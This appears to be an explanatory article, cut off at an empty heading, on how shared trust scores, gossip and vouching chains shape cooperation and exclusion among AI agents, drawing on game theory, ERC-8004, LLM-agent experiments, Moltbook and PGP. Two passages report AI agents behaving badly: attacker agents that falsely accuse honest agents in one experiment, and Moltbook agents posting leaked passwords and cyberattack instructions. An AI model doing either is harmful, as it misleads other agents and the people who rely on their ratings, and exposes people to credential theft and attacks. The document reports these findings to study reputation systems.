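# Transitive Trust and Exclusion Cascades among Interacting AI Agents

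## How agents use shared trust scores to choose partners

A trust score is a number that summarizes reports about an agent's past dealings and is meant to predict how it will behave in the next one. People have long used similar scores, like seller ratings on auction sites. Developers now build them for LLM agents, programs that use a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to choose and carry out actions, including dealings with other agents. An LLM agent might book a flight, write and run code, or pay another program for data. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce, count an agent as autonomous when it holds money or payment credentials and plans and executes transactions without needing human approval for each one.

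Such agents meet strangers because the best supplier, helper or source of data often belongs to somebody else. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes hypothetical cases in which two personal assistants bargain over holiday accommodation that both want on the same date, and a robot pays an online agent for information before accepting a job from another robot. Delegation also brings agents into contact with strangers. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), an agent with a large task can do the work itself, hand it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, return to an agent it already trusts, or try one it has never worked with. The unknown agent may be the cheapest or the most skilled.

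Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents already book travel, negotiate terms and complete purchases for people. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each briefly described their reading tastes to an agent and sent it to trade books with other people's agents.

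An unfamiliar agent can claim to be a good partner whether or not it is one. CCTI, a research centre that works on cryptographic proofs for AI agents, gives the example of a manufacturer's agent looking for a new supplier of a component. The supplier's agent replies that the supplier meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable. The manufacturer's agent cannot check these claims because the records behind them are confidential, but it can ask how the supplier treated earlier customers.

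### The loop from report to gate

*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) describes how reputation systems let parties rate each other after a transaction and use the combined ratings to help others decide whether to deal with them. For the manufacturer and the supplier, the steps are as follows.

1. The manufacturer's agent buys a batch of components from the supplier's agent.
2. It files a report on how the dealing went.
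3. The report reaches other agents, either directly or through a shared registry.
4. A scoring rule combines all reports on the supplier into one trust score.
5. Other buyers' agents look up the score and apply a gate, a rule that allows cooperation only with agents whose score or status passes a set threshold.
6. If the supplier passes, it gets new customers, and their dealings with it produce the next reports.

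Step 4 can be very simple. Under the beta reputation system, a scoring rule by Jøsang and Ismail, an agent with *r* good reports and *s* bad ones scores (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2). A newcomer with no reports starts at 0.5. Eight good reports and no bad ones raise its score to 0.9, but with one bad report it needs 17 good ones to reach that score. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) uses a refined version of this rule in Cairn, a platform where agents look up the community's opinion of a data source, service or tool before using it and submit a rating with evidence afterwards. Reports lose weight as they age, and the score also accounts for the amount of evidence behind it.

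Chard reports a case study of Cairn in production. A much larger example is ERC-8004, a standard for registries of agents and feedback on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which went live on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the registries held more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 feedback records by 13 May, but that only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that offered any service. These counts do not measure how often buyers turn sellers away because of feedback, and many of the stricter gates in the literature are still designs.

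Four systems that have been used or studied for much longer contain parts of the same loop. PGP, an encryption program, lets a user accept a stranger's cryptographic key because people the user trusts have vouched for it. EigenTrust, an algorithm for file-sharing networks, combines members' ratings of one another into one score per member, giving more weight to ratings from high-scoring members. Credit bureaus gather lenders' reports on borrowers and supply files and scores to the next lender. Governments publish sanctions lists of people and firms that banks and companies under their jurisdiction may not deal with.

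### Trusting the work and trusting the advice

Step 3 of the loop involves transitive trust, which means trusting an agent because someone you trust trusts it. Jøsang gives the example of Alice, who needs her car repaired and asks Bob, who recommends a mechanic named Eric. Bob has functional trust in Eric, meaning he expects Eric to repair cars well. Alice has referral trust in Bob, meaning she expects him to judge mechanics well and give an honest opinion. Together, these let Alice trust Eric even though she has never met him. In a longer chain, every link but the last must be referral trust, and the last must be functional trust.

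An agent can deserve trust for its work but not for its ratings of other agents. A supplier that always delivers on time may be a poor judge of other suppliers, or may have reasons to overrate them. A scoring system that gives extra weight to reports from well-rated agents assumes that agents that do good work also judge others well, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

Jøsang adds that a referral should rest on first-hand experience and not on other referrals. Otherwise one observation can circulate through the network and be mistaken for several. The sociologist Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, saw this among the sociology faculty at Columbia University in the early 1950s. The professors had little contact with their graduate students but talked about them a great deal. One professor would adopt a colleague's view of a student, a third would adopt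 it from the second, and the first would take the third's agreement as independent confirmation. Students' reputations rose quickly and fell even faster when one professor saw disappointing work.

### Scores, lists and private opinions

The network's shared judgment on an agent, its verdict, can take the form of a score, a flag or a place on a list. Each buyer can decide how high a score is high enough, whereas whoever keeps a list chooses the threshold for everyone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends rapidly blocking agents that breach trust, possibly by revoking their identity credentials, freezing the assets they have put up as security and flagging their whole transaction history for review. Like a list, this would apply one threshold to everyone, so a buyer with little to lose from such an agent would have no say in whether it was blocked.

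A public verdict also differs from a private opinion. Jøsang points out that "I trust you despite your bad reputation" is a sensible sentence, because the speaker may know something that the community does not. Some systems for LLM agents use only private opinions. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiations, each agent keeps its own evidence about each counterpart and never pools it with other agents' evidence. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent includes other agents' reports in its own estimate, weighted so that they should not overwhelm its own observations.

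A buyer with access to shared trust scores can learn from other buyers' losses, while one that relies only on its own evidence must have at least one bad dealing with every bad supplier. However, if a shared score is wrong, an agent can lose most of its partners, rather than the one it would lose if a single partner misjudged it. Exclusion occurs when most or all of a network refuses to deal with an agent.

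### Where to set the gate

Suppose that cooperating with a good partner brings a gain *g*, that cooperating with a bad one causes a loss *l*, and that refusing brings nothing either way. If *p* is the probability that the partner is good, the expected result of cooperating is

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

This is positive only if

*p* > *l*/(*g* + *l*)

The threshold is 0.5 when the loss equals the gain, 0.9 when the loss is nine times the gain, and 0.99 when the loss is 99 times the gain.

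Coleman derived the same rule by treating trust as a bet. In one of his cases, the London merchant bank Hambros advanced £200,000 within minutes, on the basis of a telephone call, so that a Norwegian shipowner could free a ship from an Amsterdam yard. Coleman doesn't say how much the bank stood to gain, but if it valued the shipowner's future business at £10,000, it needed to be more than 95% sure of repayment. Coleman argues that information is useful to someone making such a decision when it moves their estimate well above or below the threshold. A trust score that raises a buyer's estimate from 0.97 to 0.99 makes no difference if the buyer's threshold is 0.9.

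The trust threshold depends on the interaction, not the partner. Jøsang gives the example of an old, worn rope. A person who refuses to climb down it in a fire drill may sensibly use it in a real fire, though the rope is equally reliable in both cases. Similarly, Tomašev and colleagues note in their work on delegation that an agent with a high overall reputation can still fall short of what a high-stakes task requires.

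This is a problem for gates that use one fixed threshold. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' payments, cites 90 as a representative threshold for ratings. It warns that a buyer who turns a public score directly into a payment decision may risk an arbitrarily large sum, because the reputation system does not limit the payment. A threshold of 90 out of 100 suits a transaction in which the loss is nine times the gain, but only if about nine in ten agents with that score behave well, which an average of ratings does not guarantee.

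The formula assumes that refusing is worth nothing, but an agent can often do the job itself. If that alternative is worth *a*, the threshold rises to (*l* + *a*)/(*g* + *l*). The formula also assumes indifference to risk, whereas Jøsang cites Falcone and Castelfranchi's view that some losses are too large to risk, however unlikely they are. Finally, it counts only the current dealing, although a first dealing with a newcomer also gives later buyers information about the newcomer.

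### The error that leaves no record

A gate can err by admitting a bad agent or by refusing a good one. The second error is a false positive, since the gate has judged a good agent to be bad. The two errors can be compared in a hypothetical market of 1,000 suppliers, 900 of them good, where a deal with a bad supplier loses nine times the gain *g* from a deal with a good one. For a buyer who knows only this, the probability that a given supplier is good is *p* = 0.9, exactly at the threshold. Dealing once with every supplier would gain 900*g* and lose 100 × 9*g* = 900*g*, so the buyer's average gain would be zero.

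If the buyer uses a shared score whose gate rejects 90 of the 100 bad suppliers and, by mistake, 180 of the 900 good ones, it deals with 720 good suppliers and 10 bad ones. It gains 630*g* overall, whereas dealing with all 1,000 would gain it nothing. The buyer is also right to refuse the other 270, because only two in three of them are good and it needs nine in ten to break even.

Still, the 180 good suppliers have lost the buyer's business, and the buyer has lost 180*g* in forgone gains, twice the 90*g* it lost to the ten bad suppliers. The records contain only the smaller loss. They show 730 dealings, of which 720 went well, a success rate of almost 99%. An operator who looked at those records for ways to improve the system would see the ten failures but not the 180 mistaken rejections, and would probably make the gate stricter.

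In ERC-8004, as in most such systems, a client reports on an agent after the agent has done a task. An agent that is refused work therefore gets no new reports that could correct its score. Under the beta rule, a newcomer whose first customer files a bad report drops to 1/3. It then needs 17 good reports to reach 0.9, but it can't get them if every customer requires a score of 0.9. That requirement would also shut out newcomers with a clean record, since they start at 0.5.

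Agents with enough reputation to get work can also build on it. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of government for agent economies, sets a minimum reputation for access to missions. Honest work raises an agent's reputation and pay. The extra pay lets it invest in its abilities, and it then qualifies for more valuable missions, which raise its reputation further. This rewards good conduct, but two equally honest agents can end up with very different reputations and pay because one had an unlucky start.

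The more alike buyers are, the less new evidence they produce about a supplier with a low score. A buyer whose possible loss is no larger than its possible gain can deal with any supplier scoring above 0.5, and its reports will reach stricter buyers too. A buyer with good private experience of a supplier may ignore the public score. Evidence stops when every buyer applies the same threshold to the same score, as a shared list is designed to make them do. Suddenly cutting off an agent has a similar effect. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a sharp fall in an agent's reputation should immediately cancel its access rights along the whole chain of delegated tasks. This limits the damage if the agent has become untrustworthy, but if it has not, it loses the chance to show that. For agents with low trust in general, they suggest the milder measures of capping transaction values and requiring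 oversight. With small, supervised transactions, the network loses a little whenever an agent turns out to be bad, but it continues to receive reports.

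## What reputation does for cooperation among agents

A trust score helps a buyer avoid bad suppliers. It can also change how suppliers behave, because a supplier that expects future customers to read its record has a reason to treat current customers well. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity, where an agent helps a stranger and other strangers later help the agent because of it. Under direct reciprocity, the recipient returns the favour, so the same two agents have to meet again.

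### The donation game

Researchers usually model indirect reciprocity with the donation game, in which a donor chooses whether to give up an amount *c* to provide a recipient with a larger benefit *b*. For example, one agent might spend 1 unit of computing to check a file and save another agent 4 units. Everyone gains if everyone helps, but each donor saves *c* by refusing, and a recipient it never meets again cannot return the help.

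The theorists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found how much agents must know about one another for helping to survive. Suppose that when two agents meet, each is the donor once. A discriminator helps its partner unless it knows that the partner refuses to help others, and *q* is the probability that it knows the partner's record. Two discriminators each earn *b* − *c*. A defector, which never helps anyone, pays nothing and receives *b* only from discriminators that do not know its record, so it earns (1 − *q*) × *b* on average. In a population of discriminators, a defector therefore does worse than the others if

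*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*) × *b*

which simplifies to

*q* > *c*/*b*

In the file-checking example, *c*/*b* is 1/4, and two discriminators earn 3 each. If agents know a partner's record 20% of the time, a defector earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which is more than a discriminator earns. If they know it 30% of the time, the defector earns 2.8, so helping is the better choice.

Reputation can protect existing cooperation when this condition holds. Starting cooperation is harder, because a lone discriminator among defectors receives nothing and still wastes help on partners whose records it does not know. By the same arithmetic, discriminators do better than defectors only if their share of the population exceeds *c*(1 − *q*)/(*q*(*b* − *c*)). In the example, this threshold is 78% when *q* is 0.3 and 4% when *q* is 0.9.

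Mistakes in the records have the same effect as missing records. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) sets *q* at 1 − 2*μ*, where *μ* is the probability that an agent has the wrong reputation. This makes *q* 0.6 if a fifth of reputations are wrong, and zero if half are wrong, because a reputation is then no better than a coin toss.

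### Which refusals count against an agent

The derivation assumed that a discriminator keeps its good reputation when it refuses to help a defector. Whether it does depends on the assessment rule, which determines the actions that earn a good or bad reputation. Under the four best-known rules, an agent earns a good reputation by helping a good partner and a bad reputation by refusing to. The rules differ on how helping or refusing a bad partner affects the agent's reputation.

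| Assessment rule | An agent that refuses a bad partner becomes | An agent that helps a bad partner becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | bad | good |
| Simple standing | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad |
| Shunning | bad | bad |

Image scoring rates an agent only on whether it helped. An agent that refuses to help a known cheat therefore gets the same mark as a cheat, so it does better to help the cheat. Theorists regard image scoring as unstable for this reason.

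Shunning has a different fault. An agent that meets a bad partner gets a bad reputation whatever it does. Suppose that all agents start with good reputations, that everyone sees every act, and that agents accidentally fail to help 2% of the time when they mean to. After 35 rounds, more than half of them have bad reputations, although none ever meant to cheat. Under simple standing or stern judging, only about 2% have a bad reputation at any time, because an agent that accidentally failed to help regains its good reputation with its next correct choice.

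Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined every rule that labels agents good or bad based on the donor's action, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own earlier reputation. Eight of these rules, known as the leading eight, can sustain full cooperation and keep defectors out. Two of the eight, simple standing and stern judging, don't use the donor's earlier reputation. Under all eight, a good agent that refuses a bad partner remains good.

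It is less clear that people judge this way. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Tateishi and Imada (2026) asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors in short scenarios. They rated donors who refused a good recipient lower than donors who refused a bad one, as the leading eight require. But in an earlier experiment that Tateishi and Imada review, among participants who helped selectively, those who looked only at what a partner had done outnumbered those who also considered whom the partner had done it to by about two to one.

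ERC-8004 and similar rating systems for AI agents do not record refusals, because clients report only on completed tasks. An agent can therefore turn away any client, good or bad, without harming its record.

### How one disagreement becomes many

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone always agrees on who is good. Without a shared record, each agent judges the actions it sees, and it sometimes misperceives them. For example, four agents might all use stern judging and start with good opinions of one another.

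1. C helps a good partner. A sees this correctly, but B mistakes it for a refusal. A now regards C as good and B regards C as bad.
2. D helps C. To A, D has helped a good partner and is good. To B, D has helped a bad partner and is bad.
3. A helps D, so B now regards A as bad as well.
4. B refuses D, so A now regards B as bad.

After a single misreading, A and B would refuse to help each other, even though both applied the same rule correctly afterward. Under simple standing, the disagreement would spread more slowly. Helping is always good under that rule, so B would still think well of D in step 2, and the disagreement would spread only through refusals. Under image scoring, it would not spread in this way because the judgment does not depend on the recipient's reputation.

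Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, simulated a population of 90 players. A third used one of the leading eight rules, a third always helped and a third never did. With perfect information, the players who used the rule all regarded one another as good. When observers misread 5% of the actions they saw, these players regarded one another as bad 11.6% of the time. More than half of those bad opinions came from later disagreements that the misreadings had caused.

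In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues let players copy more successful strategies under such conditions. Most of the leading eight strategies failed to become established. Those that did could not sustain full cooperation, and cooperation could fall considerably when errors were common. A rule that works when agents share a public record of reputations may therefore fail when each agent keeps its own private record.

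### Generosity, finer scores and gossip

One possible repair is to forgive. In simulations by Schmid, Shati and colleagues, some players occasionally gave a good mark where their rule required a bad one. This made matters worse, because a player who forgives a defector then thinks badly of everyone who still refuses that defector. With 5% errors and 5% forgiveness, players who followed the rule mistakenly regarded defectors as good 13.9% of the time, up from 7.5%. Sometimes helping a partner they should refuse under the rule worked slightly better. It reduced how often the players thought badly of one another from 11.6% to 10.9%, but did not bring high cooperation in noisy conditions.

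Finer scores make cooperation more robust to errors. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani et al., 2023) replaced the good and bad labels with whole-number scores, for example from −5 to 5. An agent gains a point for each action an observer approves of and loses one for each action the observer disapproves of, and it counts as good at zero or above. If an observer misreads a good action by an agent at 4, the agent drops to 3 but still counts as good, so the error does not affect how observers judge whoever helps it next. With these scores, four of the leading eight kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of actions. The trust scores that developers are building for AI agents are also graded, so they have this advantage as long as agents do not reduce them to a yes or no after every interaction.

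Agents can also share their opinions of one another. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) describes agents who alternate between judging others privately and gossiping. In one version, agents repeatedly adopt the opinion of a randomly chosen peer. In the other, each agent consults a single common source with probability *Q* and adopts its view. The two versions are mathematically equivalent once the parameters are converted, so a shared trust score can have the same effect as extensive gossip between peers.

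The version with a single source shows how gossip produces agreement. Suppose observers form their opinions of an agent independently and 80% think it is good. Two observers picked at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If each consults the source with probability *Q*, both do so with probability *Q*², and then they always agree. Otherwise they agree with probability 0.68. The chance of agreement is therefore 0.76 at *Q* = 0.5 and 0.94 at *Q* = 0.9. Kawakatsu and colleagues derive the minimum amount of gossip that stabilizes cooperation, which depends on the benefit and cost of helping, the assessment rule and the error rates.

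Gossip can make observers agree without making them more accurate. If the agent in this example is good and the source is no better informed than anyone else, a fifth of observers are wrong before the gossip, and on average a fifth are wrong afterwards. But the errors now coincide. Without gossip, the agent loses about a fifth of its partners. When everyone consults the source, the agent has a four in five chance of keeping all its partners and a one in five chance of losing them all, at least until the next round of observation.

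Gossip also has to be honest. Számadó and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players in which four-fifths began as honest gossips and players could adopt whichever way of reporting was associated with success. Out of 1,700 simulations for each assessment rule, cooperation survived in 96 under simple standing, 89 under shunning, two under image scoring and none under stern judging. Honest reporting was neither rewarded nor punished, since players earned their reputations by helping and false reports did not count against them. The mix of honest and dishonest gossips therefore drifted at random. As the honest majority disappeared, reputations became unreliable and cooperation collapsed. In the terms of the first section, these players tracked functional trust and ignored referral trust. Real systems can check reports in ways that this model does not allow, but a score based only on good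 work gives an agent no reason to report truthfully.

### Experiments with AI agents

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu et al., 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which LLM agents keep and share reputations without a central score. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner and a score from −1 to 1. It may pass its opinion on to other agents, and it decides whether to stay connected to the partner.

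Ren and colleagues ran 20 agents, all using GPT-4o mini, through three scenarios. In the first, pairs of agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the second, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for them but good for the group. In the third, an investor entrusted money to a partner who could break their agreement on how to divide the proceeds. The table gives cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

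| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the gain came from the agents' own records. Gossip added two to four percentage points, little more than the variation between runs. In a group of 20, agents soon meet many of the others, so they can rely on direct experience to drop those that treated them badly. The agents in the bottom row also had memories of past encounters, but the system did not prompt them to evaluate anyone. The result may therefore partly show that LLM agents cooperate more when prompted to think about their partners' conduct.

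About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive. Agents that gossip this way might make few false accusations, but they might also be slow to warn each other about a bad partner.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) never paired the same two agents twice, so no agent had prior direct experience with its partner. The agents played the donation game, and each was told to maximize its own long-term payoff. After each decision, the recipient could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

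In theory, reputation can sustain cooperation if agents value future payoffs enough. In the model, agents alternate between giving and receiving, and they value a payoff in the next round at *γ* times the same payoff now. An agent that keeps helping loses *c* in one round and gains *b* in the next, which is worth −*c* + *γb*. If it refuses once, all later donors refuse it, and it gets nothing. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing when *γ* is at least *c*/*b*, the same ratio as in Nowak and Sigmund's condition. Without public information, or in a game with a known last round, selfish agents should always refuse.

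Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. In the game without a fixed end, six of them never helped without gossip, while GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 helped 100% of the time in its reasoning mode and 94% in its chat mode, GPT-4o mini 99%, o4-mini 98% and LLaMA 4 Maverick 94%. Kimi-K2 helped 73% of the time, Qwen3-235B 69% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 60%, with large differences between the five runs.

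The models that reason at length before acting behaved much as the theory predicts. They mostly refused to help when the game had a known last round, even with gossip, whereas some chat models kept helping. The reasoning models also criticized defectors more often, while chat models tended to describe a refusal in neutral terms. This suggests that the reasoning models helped out of self-interest, so a reputation system for such agents has to make good conduct benefit them.

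When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help, the others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. They also added two attackers that never helped, praised each other and falsely accused honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers. Replacing the messages with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had agreed on what the digits meant, and even then several models did worse than with messages. A sentence can explain why an agent refused, and an observer needs to know the reason to apply stern judging or simple standing.

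*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) varies how far reputations spread, which neither of these experiments did. Its agents learn by trial and error and are not LLMs. Each agent forms opinions from what it sees and averages them with the opinions of agents within a set radius. At radius zero, an agent relies only on its own opinions, and at an infinite radius, all agents share their opinions with each other.

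Wu and Silva had 15 agents play a prisoner's dilemma, regrouping them at random into fives every round. The agents cooperated about 95% of the time whether they shared opinions locally or with everyone, while agents without reputations learned to defect. But Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to the reward it learned from. When everyone else cooperates, a defector earns 3 from the game and a cooperator earns 2, but adding a reputation of −1 for the defector and 1 for the cooperator changes the totals to 2 and 3. An agent would therefore learn to cooperate even if no other agent treated it differently because of its record. The reputation in the reward was also an average over the whole population regardless of how far agents shared opinions, which may help explain why the sharing distance made so little difference.

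The radius mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents gather apples that stop growing back if the agents strip an area bare. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. Without reputations, the average harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent during training, then fell to about 50 as the agents learned to overharvest. With reputations, it exceeded 110 at every radius and was highest when all agents shared opinions with one another.

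That setting also gave the least equal results. Agents aimed their beams more consistently at those with bad reputations, and Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for the whole population and had less chance to recover. Sharing opinions only with neighbours kept most of the gain without this loss of equality. Agents in the experiment were assumed to report their opinions truthfully, so the results do not show whether local sharing would also limit the damage from lies.

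### Votes on Moltbook

In all these experiments, the researchers built judging into the agents' routine. Moltbook, a social network for LLM agents, provides a rating system but does not make agents use it. Its members post, comment and vote on one another's contributions, and a running total called karma serves as each agent's reputation. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days, from late January to early March 2026.

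The agents rarely downvoted anything. Posts received 19,340 downvotes and almost 3.2 million upvotes, a ratio of 0.6%. On Reddit, the human forum Moltbook is modelled on, downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes. The 6.7 million comments received 1,084 downvotes in total, and 97.3% of comments had no upvotes.

Karma also had almost no relationship to how much an agent posted and commented (a correlation of 0.05). The agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had posted four times. A bad reputation did not lead to exclusion, as posts by agents with negative karma drew 63 comments on average, well above the norm for the platform. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to provocative accounts that set off waves of automated replies. They also found unmoderated posts containing leaked passwords and instructions for cyberattacks, which they link to a lack of norm enforcement among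 the agents.

The most likely cause is the agents' instructions. A typical agent on Moltbook fetches a checklist from the platform every 30 minutes and carries it out. The checklist included reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Advice to upvote good posts appeared elsewhere, and agents ignored it until the platform made it an explicit step.

Other studies of Moltbook found more signs of social life. *MoltNet* (2026) examined 60 communities that discussed a wave of automated token-minting posts but were not overrun by them, and found complaints about the posts in half of these communities. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its number of followers, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues found 0.001. With results this far apart, it is unclear whether agents on Moltbook follow others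 because of their karma. The complaints show that agents can object to bad conduct without a rating system, but later partners have nothing to look up if the complaints don't lower anyone's score.

Moltbook is also a weak test of indirect reciprocity, since its agents had little to gain from a good reputation or to lose from a bad one. An agent that nobody upvotes can carry on as before, whereas a recipient who is refused help in the donation game does not receive the benefit *b*.

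## Trust passed along chains of vouching: the PGP web of trust

Indirect reciprocity works only if agents know whose record they are reading. This is hard to establish on an open network, where anyone can use anyone else's name. Users of PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, faced this problem long before AI agents did. Zimmermann and Callas write in *The Evolution of PGP’s Web of Trust* that one of the program's most influential features is its way of connecting people who have never met and so never had a chance to exchange keys securely.

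A PGP user has a public key and a private key. Other people encrypt messages to the user with the public key, and only the private key can decrypt them. The user also makes digital signatures with the private key, which anyone can check with the public key. The weak point is that people can be wrong about who owns a public key. The handbook of GnuPG, a free program that follows the same open standard as PGP, gives an example in which Chloe gets Alice to use one of Chloe's keys as if it were Blake's. Chloe intercepts each message from Alice to Blake, decrypts it, encrypts it again with Blake's real key and sends it on. Blake receives everything Alice wrote, so neither of them has a reason to suspect anything.

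A computer can calculate whether a particular key made a particular signature, but Sequoia PGP's *Web of Trust* explains that it cannot derive someone's key from their email address. Somebody has to supply that link. On the web, certificate authorities do this, and browsers trust them in advance to confirm which key belongs to which site. PGP needs no such authority, because any user can vouch for any other user's key by signing it. Suppose Ana meets Ben, checks his passport and compares her copy of his public key with his own. She can then sign his key and publish the signature, and anyone who trusts Ana's checks can accept Ben's key without meeting him.

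### Validity and owner trust

Anyone who relies on Ana's signature needs to know that her key is genuine and that she checks other people's keys carefully. PGP records these separately. A key is valid if it belongs to the person it names. Owner trust, a form of referral trust, is the user's confidence in the key's owner as an introducer, someone who signs other people's keys. According to O'Reilly's *Trust, Validity, and Authority*, the user tells PGP whom to trust as introducers, and PGP works out which keys are valid.

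A user can be certain that a key belongs to a friend and still distrust the friend's signatures on other keys, because he signs the key of anyone who asks. A valid key also doesn't show that its owner is honest, since a fraudster who trades under his real name can have one.

The user can give each introducer full trust, marginal trust or none. Jøsang notes that PGP keeps these settings confidential, so nobody has to tell a friend that his checks look careless. By default, GnuPG then accepts a key as valid if it meets two conditions:

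- The user signed it, or one fully trusted introducer did, or three marginally trusted introducers did. A signature counts only if the introducer's own key is valid.
- The chain of signatures from the user's key to this one has at most five steps.

The table applies this rule to a small group of people. Ana has met Ben, Cara and Dev and signed their keys. She trusts Ben fully as an introducer, and Cara and Dev marginally.

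| Owner of the key | Who signed it | Ana's trust in the owner as an introducer | Does GnuPG treat the key as valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ana | full | yes |
| Cara | Ana | marginal | yes |
| Dev | Ana | marginal | yes |
| Eva | Ben | not set | yes |
| Gus | Cara, Dev and Eva | not set | no |
| Hana | Gus | not set | no |

Eva's key is valid because Ben signed it. Gus's key has three signatures from valid keys, but Eva's signature doesn't count because Ana has not said whether she trusts Eva to check keys. If Ana gives Eva marginal trust, Gus's key becomes valid. Hana's key has only one signature, so it would still be invalid unless Ana also trusted Gus fully.

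The result also depends on how many marginally trusted introducers PGP requires. According to Jøsang, the original default was only two. Under that rule, Cara and Dev would have been enough to make Gus's key valid from the start.

### What the software cannot calculate

GnuPG can extend validity from Ana to Ben to Eva by itself, but it cannot extend owner trust that way. Hal Finney, an early PGP developer, thought many users misunderstood this. In his *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions*, he imagines a chain of five signatures, from his own on A's key through B, C and D to a stranger named Joe. The chain is useless to him unless he knows D, personally or by reputation, and trusts D as an introducer. He also has to know and trust A, B and C for the program to establish that D's key is valid.

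In practice, then, users can securely reach only the people they know and the people those people know, though the name "web of trust" suggests a much wider reach. Finney mentions the research behind the phrase "six degrees of separation", which found that about half a dozen acquaintances link any two people. A program that could follow such links automatically would connect almost everyone, but PGP lacked this ability.

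Finney suggested adding another kind of signature to vouch for someone's care in signing keys. People would give it only to those they knew well. The OpenPGP standard, which grew out of PGP, includes trust signatures of this sort. With one, a user can name an introducer for others to rely on, or allow that person to name further introducers. The chain then carries referral trust as well as identity, but each user must still decide where it starts. *A Logic of Sattestation* (2024) proves this in a formal system for reasoning about identities that vouch for one another. Whenever someone in the system trusts an identity, either they assumed that trust at the outset or a chain of delegations leads back to such an assumption.

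### The argument against passing trust on

Finney wanted trust to extend further, but Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, worried about systems in which it extends too easily. They objected to any account of trust that lets Bob add to the things Alice trusts without her consent, or even her knowledge. If Alice automatically trusts everyone Bob trusts, Bob can make her trust Rob, whom she believes to be an attacker, and she may not find out until Rob has done damage.

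In *Living in an Impossible World*, Christianson (2013) argues that trust in a computer network is a substitute for knowledge. People need it only where they cannot be certain, so each act of trust carries a risk, and a well-designed system should require as little of it as possible. In a hierarchy of certificate authorities, for example, a client who wants a stranger's key asks the local authority, which asks the authority above it, which asks another branch. To accept the answer, the client has to trust every authority along the way and, in the end, the whole tree. Christianson sees a similar explosion in the trust required when PGP users pass keys along.

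Christianson distinguishes trust from reliance, which does pass along a chain. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol whether or not she knows it. Trust matters where Alice cannot check the result, but her reliance may be harmless where she can. For example, Bob may certify her software after Carol has run public tests that Alice could repeat.

A counterexample shows why Bob's trust in Carol doesn't justify Alice's. Carol keeps a backup of Bob's secret key, and an emergency forces her to either publish it, so that Bob can still get it, or destroy it, so that nobody else can. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of characters. Bob knows this message means Carol has destroyed the key, but Alice, who doesn't know Bob's security policy, thinks the string is the key. Bob was right to trust Carol and has told Alice nothing false, but Alice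 would be wrong to believe Carol, because Carol's honesty with Bob did not oblige her to be honest with Alice.

Another of Christianson's cases is closer to a rating system. Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always looked after his car well. But Carol gives Bob better service than her other customers because she is attracted to him. Bob's report is honest and his trust in Carol is justified, but Alice gets a worse deal than she expected.

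### Conditions for a chain

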